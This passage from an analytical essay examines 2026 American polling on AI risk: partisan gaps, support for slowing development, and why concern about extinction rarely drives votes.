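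The questions also differed. Most of the 16 concerns, such as scams, have nothing to do with extinction and could worry people of any party. When the researchers checked each concern separately, they found conservatives slightly less worried about inequality and bias, and reported no difference on the other 14. However, they listed a link only if the correlation was stronger than 0.15. YouGov's 2026 gap between liberals and conservatives corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, and less once moderates are included, so a split on superintelligence nearly that large could have gone unlisted. Participants also read a definition of superintelligence that described AI outperforming people and did not mention anyone dying.

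The analysis could also have missed a political effect for two reasons. The three political measures (general, economic and social) overlap heavily, so it is hard to attribute an effect to any one of them. The sample of 403 paid online participants was also small and may not resemble the country, although it was probably large enough to detect a gap of YouGov's size more often than not.

Timing seems the best explanation, because several polls with different questions suggest that the parties moved apart during 2026. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a modest difference between the parties in overall ratings of AI. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI in early summer. The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, also asked about its pace, in a poll reported in October in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow,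 2026).

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | negative about AI | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Labow, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

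In the Annenberg poll, age mattered more than party, with 53% of adults under 30 negative about AI compared with 32% of those 65 and over. The second and fourth rows of the table are the most comparable, since both are about speed, and the partisan gap grew from 5 points to 22 between them. But the two pollsters used different wording and different kinds of panel, which may explain some of the growth. The gap can also vary with the question. When YouGov asked about any technology ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

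None of these polls was taken between early June and mid-September, so it is unclear exactly when the gap grew. The news in September may have been one cause. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown that month, and that President Trump opposed one because China might gain an advantage.

People often take their view of a policy from their own side's leaders. In experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, students supported a generous or a harsh welfare policy depending on which one they thought their party favoured, and believed they had judged it on its content. A Republican voter who heard about extinction risk and Trump's response in the same news report may have responded mainly to Trump. This would explain why the warnings raised concern among liberals but not conservatives. It would also mean that people who first hear the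 claim now hear it with a political label it did not have in 2023.

The split is still far from complete. A majority of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and similar shares of both parties want the government to give high priority to keeping it under human control. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. Fox News (2026) found in April that 51% of voters trusted the Democrats more on AI and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. When Labow's poll offered more choices, 23% preferred the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

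### Support for slowing down

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and did before the warnings of September 2026. In February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Labow's poll found 64% in late September. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, so the two results don't prove that opinion was unchanged, but they give no sign of a large rise.

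People are more divided about stopping. In September, CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe, and nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development. The condition on the pause probably explains much of the difference between the two polls, because a pause "until safety is proven" sounds temporary and reasonable, and supporters may imagine it lasting a few months.

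Support for caution also persists when a poll raises the possibility of falling behind other countries. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred developing AI carefully to manage its risks over developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China. Voters agreed much less about who should regulate it.

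It is harder to show that warnings about extinction produce this support. The Existential Risk Observatory's April 2023 study measured support for an AI moratorium after people saw a news item, but it had no comparison group. Johanna's randomised experiment is better evidence, and it found that support for a six-month pause was highest after the frightening article. Neither study shows whether people would act on that support. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments on other kinds of behaviour and found that even a fairly large change in people's intentions led to a much smaller change in what they did.

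### Why worried people vote on other matters

In May 2026, 40% of voters said it was extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But few voters bring up AI unprompted. In July, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters which one issue they most wanted to hear congressional candidates discuss, without offering any options. The economy came first with 29%, followed by government ethics with 9% and immigration with 7%. Fewer than 4% said AI, too few for Pew to list it.

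In The Argument's poll, which Jain reported, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only about 2% of all voters both thought so and ranked AI among their top two issues. In total, 6% of voters ranked AI in their top two, so about two-thirds of that 6% did not think extinction was likely. They may have been thinking of jobs or nearby data centres.

Voters who thought extinction likely seem to have ranked AI about the same as everyone else did. About 7% of them put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. The published percentages are rounded, so the real difference could be somewhat larger or close to zero. If fear of extinction were influencing votes, the 7% figure should be much higher.

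The magazine's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because a person can care a great deal about something and still rank it third. Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical as long as voters see no effect on their lives. That is probably part of the answer, but people do vote on problems that have not affected them. Around 1980 the political scientists Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found that Americans' votes depended more on how they thought the national economy was doing than on their own finances. Concern about AI is likewise mostly about society. In the Clearer Thinking study, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives, and Travis M. reports that only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society.

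A voter also needs a reason to think that one candidate would reduce the danger. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 10% whoever wins. However worried they are, this gives them no reason to prefer either candidate, and if one seems more likely to lower rents, they will vote for that candidate. Many Americans are in roughly this position, since the largest group in Labow's poll trusted neither party on AI. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better.

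Some people doubt that anyone can do much about the risk from AI. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, who brought up *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody". He then said that he could do nothing to control AI and that it was going to evolve. Someone who thinks this would see no point in basing a vote on AI.

Congressional staff seem to know how little the issue counts with voters. In a spring 2026 survey, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff to name the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included the cost of living. A member of Congress who shares this view has little to fear from ignoring the majority that wants AI to slow down, whereas a company that opposes a new rule will notice how the member votes.

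A small group can have more influence than a worried majority if its members vote on a single issue. American opponents of gun control have shown this for decades. If even half of the 6% who put AI in their top two issues changed their vote because of it, they could decide a close race. But they would have to want the same thing, and people who fear for their jobs may want different laws from those who fear extinction.

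These measures of salience all date from before September 2026, and salience may have risen since. Ortutay and Sanders reported that by October data centres had become prominent in several major political races. This does not necessarily mean that more people were voting on extinction risk, because data centres can also raise worries about electricity bills and water.

Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain, worried that it might take a crisis to make AI a leading issue. Jain compared the situation to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. That became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it. The poll contained a hint of the same pattern for AI. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing,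 where workers are already most exposed to it. Voters can't respond to extinction after it happens, so a crisis that changed their priorities would have to be smaller, and they would have to see it as a sign of something worse.
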